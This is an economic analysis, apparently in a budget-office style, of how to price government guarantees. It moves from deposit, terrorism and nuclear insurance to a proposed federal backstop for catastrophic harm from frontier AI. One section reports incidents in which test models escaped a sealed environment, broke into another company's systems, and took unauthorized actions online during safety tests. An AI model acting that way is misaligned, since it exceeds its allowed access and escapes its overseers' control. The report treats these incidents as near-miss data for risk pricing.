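A guarantee can also change the risk it covers. In the deposit insurance example, the bank with 10 percent asset volatility costs 0.71 to insure. If it pays that fee and then raises its volatility to 20 percent, the guarantee is worth 3.59, and the bank's shareholders gain 2.88 on capital of 10. Charging 3.59 from the start wouldn't remove the incentive to take more risk, because the bank would pay the same fee however much risk it took.

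The fee has to respond to what the insured party does, which is difficult if the insurer can't see it. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* (Phaup and Torregrosa, 2001), a CBO paper, describes how Britain's terrorism program at first gave no discount to businesses that installed security cameras or hired guards. The program later added discounts, but still divided the country into just two price zones. A fee based only on each firm's own risk can also be too low. *The pricing of deposit insurance in the presence of systematic risk* (Lee, Lin and Tsai, 2015) estimates that such premiums leave a deposit insurer with net losses when banks can fail together.

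Deductibles and co-payments work even when the insurer can't observe precautions, because the insured party bears part of any loss. They work much less well when a firm is nearly insolvent, because it has little left to lose. This was true of the thrifts that gambled in the 1980s and the steelmaker that stopped contributing to its pension plan. *Deposit insurance and market discipline*, a review from the Center for Global Development, finds that the design of deposit insurance has a large effect on how well it works. To value a guarantee, an analyst still has to guess how much riskier the insured will become. Ruud, for example, assumed that troubled banks would raise their volatility by 60 percent.

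### Promises that change after a loss

After a loss, the government may honor a different guarantee from the one analysts priced, as it did with insolvent thrifts and multiemployer pension plans. In an IMF chapter on large banks, Lambert, Ueda and colleagues (2014) explain that such decisions are hard to avoid because rescuing a large bank that is already failing is often better for society, even though it transfers a lot of money from taxpayers. This gives the government good reason to break limits that it sensibly set in advance.

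The Bush administration's original plan for terrorism insurance had a $100 billion limit, and Phaup and Torregrosa doubted that the government could ignore losses above it. The limit on nuclear liability raises the same doubt. If there is an even chance that Congress would pay the $33.7 billion of losses above the limit in a $50 billion accident, the expected federal cost of such an accident is $16.9 billion. No data can supply that probability, but an estimate based on the written contract sets it to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

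A big advantage of charging for a loss afterwards rather than in advance is that nobody needs to know its probability. This worked for the FDIC after 2023 because most large banks were healthy enough to pay. The surcharge for terrorism losses and the nuclear operators' retrospective premiums have never really been tested. Both would depend on Congress insisting on payment and on the payers surviving the event. A few AI developers exposed to a common shock would be less likely to survive.

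### Losses that no traded asset tracks

The put option in the two-state market has an exact price because an investor can copy its payoffs with shares and cash. Suppose instead that a government guarantees to pay $100 after an accident that has a 1 percent chance of happening, and no traded asset moves with the accident. Nobody can copy that payoff, so ruling out arbitrage shows only that the price lies between zero and $100.

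A partial link to the market narrows the range of possible prices somewhat. If the accident could happen only when the market falls, the guarantee would have to cost less than $65, the price of a contract that pays $100 in every fall. Market prices fix the total risk-neutral probability of a fall at 0.65, but they don't show how to divide it between falls with an accident and falls without one. Each division gives a different price for the guarantee, and all of these prices are consistent with the market.

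Analysts can narrow the range by excluding prices that would make the contract an implausibly good deal. In the market that van Binsbergen and colleagues describe, investors earn an average of 6 percent for bearing a volatility of 20 percent, or 0.3 per unit of risk. The accident guarantee has an expected payout of $1 and a standard deviation of $9.95. If its seller can't earn more than 0.3 per unit of risk either, the price is at most

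1 + 0.3 × 9.95 = $3.98.

The lower limit is still zero. For a rarer accident with the same expected payout, say a one-in-10,000 chance of paying $10,000, the upper limit rises to $31. The range is therefore widest for the rare, very large losses that governments are most often asked to cover. The method also assumes that standard deviation is a good measure of risk, which is doubtful for a contract that nearly always pays nothing.

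Lucas would allow extra sources of risk in an option model of pension insurance, provided investors want no premium for the part of the risk that no traded asset tracks. That assumption makes the valuation simpler. It is reasonable for an isolated fraud or fire, but not for an event large enough to damage the whole economy.

Pension insurance is an easier case because its losses do move with the stock market. Lucas points out that PBGC could reduce its risk by selling stock index futures or buying put options on an index. In 2013 it instead held a good deal of its assets in shares, which added to the risk. An insurer of nuclear accidents or terrorism has no comparable hedge, apart from private reinsurance for the losses reinsurers are willing to cover.

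### Probabilities that nobody knows

The accident example took the 1 percent chance as known, but experts disagree widely about the probability of terrorism and the worst nuclear accidents. An insurer that simply averages their estimates will charge the same whether they all say 1 percent or their estimates range from 0.2 to 1.8 percent and average 1 percent. Many insurers instead add an ambiguity loading, an extra charge for not knowing the probability. One way to calculate it is to give extra weight to the most pessimistic estimate. With half the weight on the average and half on 1.8 percent, $100 million of coverage costs $1.4 million a year instead of $1 million.

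Some of this charge is justified. If an insurer has 10,000 independent policies that each pay $1 million, and the yearly chance of a claim on each is known to be 1 percent, yearly claims will usually be between about $80 million and $120 million. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent for all the policies, claims will be near either $20 million or $180 million. Selling more policies doesn't diversify this risk away, because the same mistake about the probability affects all of them.

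After September 11, some insurers cut their coverage for damage on the ground from $1.5 billion to $50 million per airline for each attack. Phaup and Torregrosa wrote a few weeks later that the right price for terrorism insurance was unknown. They thought politicians would probably set federal premiums too low to keep coverage affordable. They suggested that charging more than expected losses would encourage private insurers to return.

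Their evidence from hurricanes shows that such charges can shrink with experience. Reinsurance rates rose 75 percent in the two and a half years around Hurricane Andrew in 1992, partly because the storm had used up reinsurers' capital and partly because insurers now expected larger losses. The industry largely recovered within five years. Terrorism is harder to learn about because attackers try to be unpredictable.

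When there are too few past losses to estimate an average cost reliably, an analyst can publish costs for several scenarios instead. This shows which disagreement matters most, though it doesn't produce a price. For the nuclear liability limit, the assumed frequency of a catastrophe mattered far more than the assumed amount of damage.

### Losses without a known limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that economists may not need a separate theory of ambiguity because the ordinary theory of risk already explains why people should fear unknown probabilities. He also argued that, under some assumptions, the theory implies this fear should be infinite.

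Weitzman's argument starts with a bell curve for consumption growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Analysts have to estimate the curve's spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that the data allow gives a curve with fat tails, where the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size. More data makes the tails thinner but never removes them. In standard models, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially on the same scale as people become poorer. For extreme enough losses, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so people would give up an unlimited amount today to have one more certain unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

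A government's average payout in dollars can be infinite too, although this takes fatter tails. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that damage exceeds $1 billion, and the chance that it exceeds x billion dollars is 0.01/x^b. The government pays for everything above $1 billion, up to a limit on total damage. Its average yearly payout is:

| b | Limit of $100 billion | Limit of $1 trillion | Limit of $10 trillion | No limit |
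|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1.24 | $28 million | $34 million | $37 million | $42 million |
| 1 | $46 million | $69 million | $92 million | Infinite |
| 0.8 | $76 million | $149 million | $265 million | Infinite |

The second row uses the exponent that fitted the nuclear insurance inputs. When b is 1, every tenfold increase in the limit adds $23 million, so the total grows without bound as the limit rises.

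Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, recommends this kind of test. A planner setting building rules near an earthquake fault could consider the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000, and see whether the best rule stops changing. He accepts that the dismal theorem is correct but thinks its conditions are too extreme. If an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. Limiting that value, or how bad the outcome can be, removes the infinity.

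Nordhaus also checked how fat the tail of past economic disasters was. In data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods. The tail exponent was 4.2 for these declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. Using 3 as a typical value, he calculated that the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

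That threshold appears to be too high by one. His exponents describe the chance of a decline beyond a given size, but his condition uses the probability density, whose exponent is one lower. Using the density's exponent throughout, a coefficient of 3 would be enough, or 2.4 for the worst declines. Weitzman considers 2 plausible, so Nordhaus's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. Nordhaus found no proof that any real risk meets the conditions, though he named asteroids, "robotic enslavement" and financial meltdowns as reasons to keep watching for one.

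Weitzman's main answer is that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the limit. He set a minimum level of consumption based on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Raising the value they put on survival from 100 to 1,000 times their yearly consumption lowers the minimum from about 1 percent of today's level to about 0.1 percent, and makes an extra dollar in the worst case worth roughly 100 times as much. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman adds that Nordhaus criticizes the standard formula for the value of consumption but uses it in his own climate models, so their results rest on an equally uncertain choice.

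Nordhaus has the better case on whether the expected loss is infinite, but Weitzman has the better case on how little anyone knows about its size if it is finite. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Even when the expected loss is finite, unlikely outcomes can dominate it. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning those with a chance of 5 percent or less.

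Unlike climate damage, the payout on a government guarantee can be limited by law. Weitzman accepts that knowing the maximum damage for certain in advance solves his problem. With a $100 billion limit, the average payout in the table is between $10 million and $76 million for every value of b, which is a wide range but a usable one. The limit doesn't reduce the damage, however, and victims bear whatever the government doesn't pay.

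The limit also has to hold after a disaster. If b is 1 and there is a one-in-four chance that Congress would raise the limit to $10 trillion, the average payout rises from $46 million to about $58 million. Even a tiny chance that Congress would pay without any limit makes the average infinite again. In practice the size of the economy sets a maximum, but that maximum is far higher than any limit Congress would write into a law.

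## A federal guarantee for frontier AI developers: proposals and available data

Several researchers want the federal government to guarantee payment for part of the damage if an AI system causes a catastrophe. The guarantee would compensate third parties (the people and businesses the system harms) once the damage exceeds what the developer and private insurers can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives three examples of such catastrophes: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system.

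A guarantee of AI companies' debts, or of loans for data centers, would be a different liability because it would pay lenders when a borrower couldn't repay, whether or not the borrower had harmed anyone. A borrower might default only because customers bought less AI than expected, and a developer could cause a disaster and still repay its lenders. The government could value this guarantee like its other business loans, using corporate bond yields.

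### The proposals

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rare extreme losses. Stetler argues that this arrangement would also help the government detect new threats earlier.

Gregory Allen made a more cautious proposal in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. His plan follows the nuclear model. Private insurance would cover losses first, up to about $500 million, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions and then the government. The amounts come from a July 2026 report by 37 authors, which appears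 to be GovAI's. Allen wants Congress to prepare the federal layer now but wait for better loss data before authorizing it.

Unlike the Price-Anderson Act for large reactors, this proposal would commit the government in advance to pay for damage above the industry's layers of coverage. CSIS also argues that if private insurers learn to cover AI, the federal layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That is true only in cash terms, as it has been for terrorism insurance.

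*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. Because their own money would be at stake, the members would enforce safety standards, review each other's incidents and share safety research. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related plan in which developers share any liability that one of them can't pay. This might lead them to set up a mutual voluntarily. Either arrangement could reduce the layer of losses that the government covers, but neither could cover a loss larger than the developers' combined resources.

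Many of these authors have a stake in the outcome. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) identifies him as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and Kvist and Dattani co-founded the company. People from AIUC, other insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the July report. They favor government involvement, but they also warn that federal terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and may encourage risk-taking. Allen recommends licensed private auditors for AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that funded his work.

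Congress would also have to define the event that triggers payment, because an analyst can't otherwise tell which losses to count. CSIS cites the drugmaker Merck, which spent years in a $1.4 billion dispute with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war. Allen suggests specifying the type of AI failure, a minimum total loss and an official who certifies the event.

### Legislation

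As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to propose a federal guarantee for frontier AI developers, so CBO has had no such bill to score. Lawmakers have focused on safety rules and liability. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft safety bill (Ghaffary 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). More bills are likely, since Democrats plan to introduce many once they take control of Congress (Claims Journal 2026, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*).

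*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration favors using legal liability to enforce AI safety. Liability law would affect the cost of a guarantee that covers only what developers legally owe. If victims could win more lawsuits, the expected payout would rise even if AI systems became no more dangerous.

Much of the liability might also fall on developers' business customers. Developers' standard contracts usually limit what they owe a business customer to a year's fees, except in copyright and similar claims. A hospital or bank that used a faulty model could therefore have to pay for most of the harm, which a guarantee limited to developers would not cover.

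### What private insurers cover

More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to CSIS, and regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

The coverage that developers can buy is small compared with the losses under discussion:

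| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest limits on specialist AI policies | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported coverage for emerging AI risks, October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Private layer in the July 2026 report | About $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Industry pool in the July 2026 report | Low tens of billions |
| Anthropic's cash before its stock market listing | About $131 billion |

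Insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

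Judging by the cash figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proposed federal layers may start too low. If taxpayers should pay only what a developer can't, the layer for a company like Anthropic could start well above $20 billion or $30 billion. But not all of that cash is available for victims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and after a disaster the company might struggle to raise more money.

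Existing premiums are weak evidence of the risk. The July report estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI and don't charge for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered captives, insurers that a company owns to cover itself. A captive's premium isn't a market price, because the same shareholders own both the insurer and the company it covers.

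The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That is plausible for everyday losses, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and we can learn little from its growth about a catastrophe that private insurers can't absorb.

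### Claims, incidents and safety tests

AI losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS cites data showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. These claims could help insurers price the lower layers. But they concern issues like copyright, false statements and fraud, and none came from the kind of catastrophe the government would cover.

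The incidents of 2026 are more relevant. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Meta reported a similar case in August. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. None of these incidents caused substantial harm.

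An analyst could treat them as near misses, much as nuclear engineers use records of failed pumps and generators. Ten cases in 122 tests is a rate of 8 percent, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 percent. This rate applies to safety tests, not ordinary use, and it doesn't show how often such an action would cause billions of dollars of damage. A nuclear risk model includes estimates for each later step in an accident, but those estimates are missing here.

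Better incident reporting would help. Illinois now requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and CSIS and the July report both call for a national database modeled on the one for aviation near misses. A White House task force has recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). To calculate an incident rate from these reports, though, an analyst also needs to know how much people used the systems. One index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent in a year, but if use grew faster, the rate fell.

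Safety evaluations can't yet supply the data needed to price a guarantee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the field still lacks methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and a system of certified assessors. Some developers also restrict access to their most capable models, so insurers can't examine them.

### Expert estimates

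Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is a yearly risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105,

or about 1 percent. An even spread is probably wrong, because Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries mainly about much more capable future systems. A one-year guarantee today would therefore face much less of this risk than one issued later in the decade.

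His estimate also concerns human extinction, which is the wrong event for pricing a guarantee because no victims or government would remain. Pricing one requires the probability of disasters that cost perhaps $50 billion or $500 billion, after which a government could still compensate victims. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still think such a disaster fairly likely.

### Adapting the terrorism data call

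Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest a way to estimate the cost of such disasters. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate their total losses and divide them between themselves and the government under the program's rules. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, involving attacks on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion.

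All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the federal terrorism insurance program's data collection since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. It would also show how losses from one event add up across the industry, which no insurer can see from its own policies.

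The exercise would estimate damage but not probability, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers only work out its cost. For the same reason, it may do less to discourage exaggerated fears than Carpenter and colleagues hope. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies might report small losses even from an enormous disaster, so the Treasury would have to ask about uninsured harm as well.

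Another difficulty is that an AI catastrophe could be global, with one failure setting off others. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the damage would still resemble losses insurers already know how to estimate, such as those from a large cyberattack. That seems reasonable for a single failure but less so for a chain of them.

### Share, option and bond prices

Until recently, analysts had few market prices to work with. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Options on the shares began trading on November 23 (*Anthropic mit Optionsmarkt-Debüt*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Lawyers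 were preparing a listing for OpenAI in September (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*), but the company apparently hadn't gone public by late November.

Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest record, with two decades of share prices as well as traded options and rated bonds. But its share price depends heavily on advertising, and SpaceX's depends partly on rockets and satellites. Anthropic's share price reflects the AI business much more directly, but by early December the shares had traded for only about two weeks, whereas Ruud used 260 days of prices for each bank.

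### Why losses could coincide

One faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Such a mistake makes a single developer's losses larger. An industry pool also faces the risk that several developers suffer losses together, which could happen for at least four reasons.

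Developers use similar training methods, so their systems may fail in similar ways. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all took unauthorized actions online in tests disclosed within a few weeks of each other. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because the tests may have been similar and one disclosure may have prompted others.

Weaknesses can also spread between developers, who copy successful techniques and rely on some of the same open-source software. An attacker who gets around one model's safeguards can try the same method on others.

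Some developers share suppliers. Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, according to PitchBook (2026). An attack on those data centers could affect both companies.

Frontier AI developers also have customers in common. If a bank uses models from two developers and both contribute to a failure, its customers may sue both.

There is no record of catastrophic losses from which to measure the correlation, but an example shows how much it could matter. Suppose five developers each have $500 million of insurance and each promise $4 billion a year to a shared pool, which can therefore pay $20 billion a year. Three of them each cause $30 billion of damage. If the disasters happen in different years, the government pays, in billions of dollars,

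3 × (30 − 0.5 − 20) = 28.5.

If all three happen in the same year, the pool pays only once, and the government pays

90 − 1.5 − 20 = 68.5.

If the three developers are then unable to pay their shares, the pool has only $8 billion and the government pays $80.5 billion.

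## Pricing the AI guarantee with each method

Suppose Congress guaranteed part of the losses that frontier AI developers cause to third parties. The developers and their insurers would pay the first $10 billion of each year's losses, the government would pay the next $90 billion, and nobody would have to cover losses above $100 billion. The government would charge no fee and recover nothing afterwards. A $50 billion disaster would cost the government $40 billion, while a $300 billion disaster would cost it $90 billion and leave victims with $200 billion of losses.

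Nobody knows how likely such disasters are, so all the probabilities used here to price the contract are assumptions. The developers' debts and volatilities are also assumptions.

### The put formula

Suppose a developer has assets of $1.5 trillion, about what investors thought Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading, and owes $50 billion due in one year. If its assets have a volatility of 60 percent, d1 in Merton's formula is 5.97, d2 is 5.37, and a guarantee of the whole $50 billion costs about $190 (not $190 million). At a volatility of 100 percent, the guarantee costs about $21 million, or 0.04 percent of the debt.

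The formula gives a sensible price for the risk to lenders, which is not the risk in question here. Because the company has little debt, its value would have to fall by about 97 percent within the year before lenders lost money. Miller (2024), in *How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt*, applied the same method to listed American companies from 1971 to 2022. Software companies had an average asset volatility of 66 percent, tied for the highest of any industry, but the cost of guaranteeing their debt averaged only 3 percent of the value of their shares. The median cost was zero in every industry.

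The method can also miss sudden failures. Using Signature Bank's share price when regulators closed it in 2023, Miller estimated that a guarantee of its deposits was worth $194 million. But the FDIC put its loss from the failure at $1.83 billion.

The AI guarantee would pay people harmed by the developer's systems, whether or not the developer could repay its lenders. Its cost therefore depends on the damage, which could go from zero to $100 billion in a day while the company was still worth $1.5 trillion.

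### A liability that jumps

The exchange-option model of pension insurance already allows for an uncertain strike price, but it assumes that pension liabilities move gradually with interest rates. An AI developer's liability to victims would stay near zero until a disaster happened and then jump.

Suppose for a moment that Congress covered only the damage a developer couldn't pay for itself. Ignoring interest, the guarantee would be worth

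λ × [H × N(d1) − A × N(d2)],

where d1 = [ln(H/A) + σ²/2] / σ and d2 = d1 − σ.

λ is the risk-neutral probability of a disaster during the year. H is the average damage if one happens, and A is the average value of what the developer then has left to pay claims. σ measures the uncertainty about the ratio of damage to assets just after the disaster.

If H is $60 billion, A is $100 billion and σ is 1, the part in brackets is

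60 × 0.496 − 100 × 0.156 = 14.1.

With a 1 percent chance of a disaster, the guarantee is worth $141 million. The developer can afford the average disaster, but the government pays when the damage is unusually large or the developer has unusually little left. A worse disaster would probably leave the developer with less, because it would do more harm to the developer's business. A correlation of −0.5 between damage and remaining assets could raise σ from 1 to 1.22, and the guarantee would then be worth $193 million.

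This determines the formula but not the value of λ, which multiplies everything else and has to come from another source. As λ rises from 0.1 to 5 percent, the first estimate rises from $14 million to $707 million.

λ can't be estimated from the share price either. If a disaster would cost shareholders $100 billion, a 1 percent risk-neutral chance of one this year lowers the company's value by $1 billion, or less than 0.1 percent. That is too small to detect in shares with an annual volatility of 60 percent, which move by nearly 4 percent on an ordinary day.

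### Share options and borrowing costs

Options on a standalone developer such as Anthropic could at least put a ceiling on λ. Say the shares trade at $100 and a one-year put with a strike of $20 costs 40 cents. If a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, the put would pay $20, so the risk-neutral chance of a catastrophe can't be more than

0.40/20 = 2 percent.

The true figure could be far lower, since the shares might also collapse because customers lost interest or a rival built something better. The ceiling would be 4 percent if the catastrophe left the shares at $10, and this put would give no ceiling if the shares stayed above $20.

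The guarantee is harder to price for a diversified parent such as Alphabet. A $100 billion bill is 2.5 percent of the value of a $4 trillion company, so the price of a put that pays only after a collapse would contain almost no information about the risk of such a bill.

Comparing the prices of puts on an index of AI developers with the prices of puts on each developer, as Kelly and colleagues did for banks, would measure expected help for shareholders. The contract helps them by relieving developers of up to $90 billion in claims. But that is only 6 percent of the value of one $1.5 trillion company, and ordinary changes in volatility and correlation could easily hide its effect on put prices. Index puts would also respond to a general crash in AI shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on AI insurance by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company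 and his colleagues, lists several possible causes of such a crash, including disappointing profits, new regulation and a catastrophe.

Borrowing costs have the same weakness. If a standalone developer pays 3 percentage points more than the Treasury and its lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, the risk-neutral chance of default is 5 percent a year. The bond price doesn't show whether a tenth or a hundredth of those defaults would follow a catastrophe, so λ could be 0.5 or 0.05 percent. Alphabet's borrowing costs would contain even less information about λ, because its lenders can rely on its advertising revenue.

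If developers' borrowing costs fell the week Congress passed the guarantee, the drop would be decent evidence of how much lenders had gained, but it wouldn't show how much taxpayers had promised to victims.

### Expected loss with a market loading

The simplest estimate multiplies the government's maximum payment by the chance of having to make it, then scales the result up for risk. In billions of dollars a year:

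| Chance of a loss of $100 billion or more | Expected payment | Price at 2 times expected payment | Price at 5 times expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.0 | 22.5 |

The highest price is 125 times the lowest. The probability accounts for a factor of 50 and the loading for only 2.5, so better evidence on the probability would narrow the range far more than a better theory of risk. The table leaves out smaller disasters. A 2 percent chance of a $30 billion loss would add $0.4 billion to the expected payment.

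There is a good case for some loading, because a catastrophe that frightened investors away from AI would hurt the whole market. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT was released. They also warn that a disaster that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown.

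But a loading of 2 to 5 is a market price, similar to the multiples CBO takes from corporate bonds. The simple formula for taxpayers' own risk aversion gives a much smaller loading, only about 1.2 with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, even if a disaster left incomes 10 percent lower.

A private reinsurer, unlike the government, would also have to set capital aside. If it wanted an extra 4 percent a year on $90 billion, that would add $3.6 billion to its price, which would then run from $3.7 billion to $8.1 billion across the whole range of probabilities. The range is proportionally narrower because the same $3.6 billion is added to every estimate, not because the reinsurer knows more about the risk.

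### Five developers and one shock

Now suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected total is $2.5 billion whether they are independent or all fail together, but different people bear it:

| Part of the year's total loss | Who pays | Expected loss if independent | Expected loss if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | Developers and insurers | $490 million | $100 million |
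| $10 billion to $100 billion | Government | $2,009 million | $900 million |
| Above $100 billion | Victims | $0.5 million | $1,500 million |

If disasters at different developers are independent, losses exceed $100 billion only when at least three developers have one in the same year, which happens about once in 100,000 years. If disasters always hit all the developers together, losses total $250 billion once in a century.

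The common shock more than halves the government's expected cost, because the limit stops its payments at $90 billion and most of the cost moves to victims. A budget office that scored only the written contract would therefore find that correlation makes the guarantee cheaper. But Congress would face heavy pressure to help the victims. If Congress were certain to pay for the damage above the limit, the government's expected cost would be $2.4 billion with a common shock and about $2.0 billion without one.

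Even a small correlation between developers' risks changes the result. If a tenth of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, the expected loss above $100 billion is about $150 million, 300 times the figure for independent developers.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, which suggests that many of the developers' customers share a supplier. They think shared losses are low or manageable today but expect that to change quickly. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu 2026) recommends that insurers map which customers depend on which models and suppliers, because reuse of the same model can make a seemingly local risk correlated across customers. Such a map would help insurers estimate how far one failure might spread, but not how often to expect failures.

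### Paying experts to be honest

Without a loss history, the government could ask experts how likely disasters are. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a compulsory federal program that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

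Trout contrasts this with the fees that nuclear operators once paid for federal protection, which depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could not lower its fee after choosing the plant's size.

Experts may not answer honestly or think hard about a survey, and nobody can check their answers against the truth. Trout would therefore pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score is

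ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ x_j × ln(y_j / x_j).

The first part is the information score, where x_k is the share of experts who chose the same answer as this expert and ȳ_k is the geometric average of the predictions of that share. The second part is the prediction score, summed over all possible answers, where y_j is this expert's prediction for answer j and α sets how much predictions count. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) describes the second part as a penalty that shrinks as the prediction approaches the actual shares.

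Here is an invented survey on the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster:

| Answer | Share who chose it | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 30% | 50% | −0.51 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 1% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |

The method rewards the answer "above 1%" because it was more common than people expected. An expert whose predictions matched the averages would get a prediction score of −0.12 times α, and one who predicted the shares exactly would get zero.

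The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the chance is above 1 percent will expect that answer to be more common than the average respondent predicts, and so expects to gain by giving it. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out the strong conditions the proof needs, including a large group and a shared starting view of how likely each opinion is.

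Developers have a reason to understate the risk. If the fee equaled the expected payment, lowering the survey's result from 1.0 to 0.9 percent would save the industry $90 million a year. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, and fine anyone who colluded. But if the agency ignored a developer's own answer, the developer could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees without raising its own.

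The scoring method has its own weaknesses. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that some dishonest patterns of answers score at least as well as honesty, such as everyone swapping the labels for "high" and "low." *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that honesty has less of an advantage when people already know how common each answer is. This could be a serious problem because AI researchers often state their estimates in public. Trout would stop participants from surveying experts just before the official survey, but they would still know what their colleagues have published.

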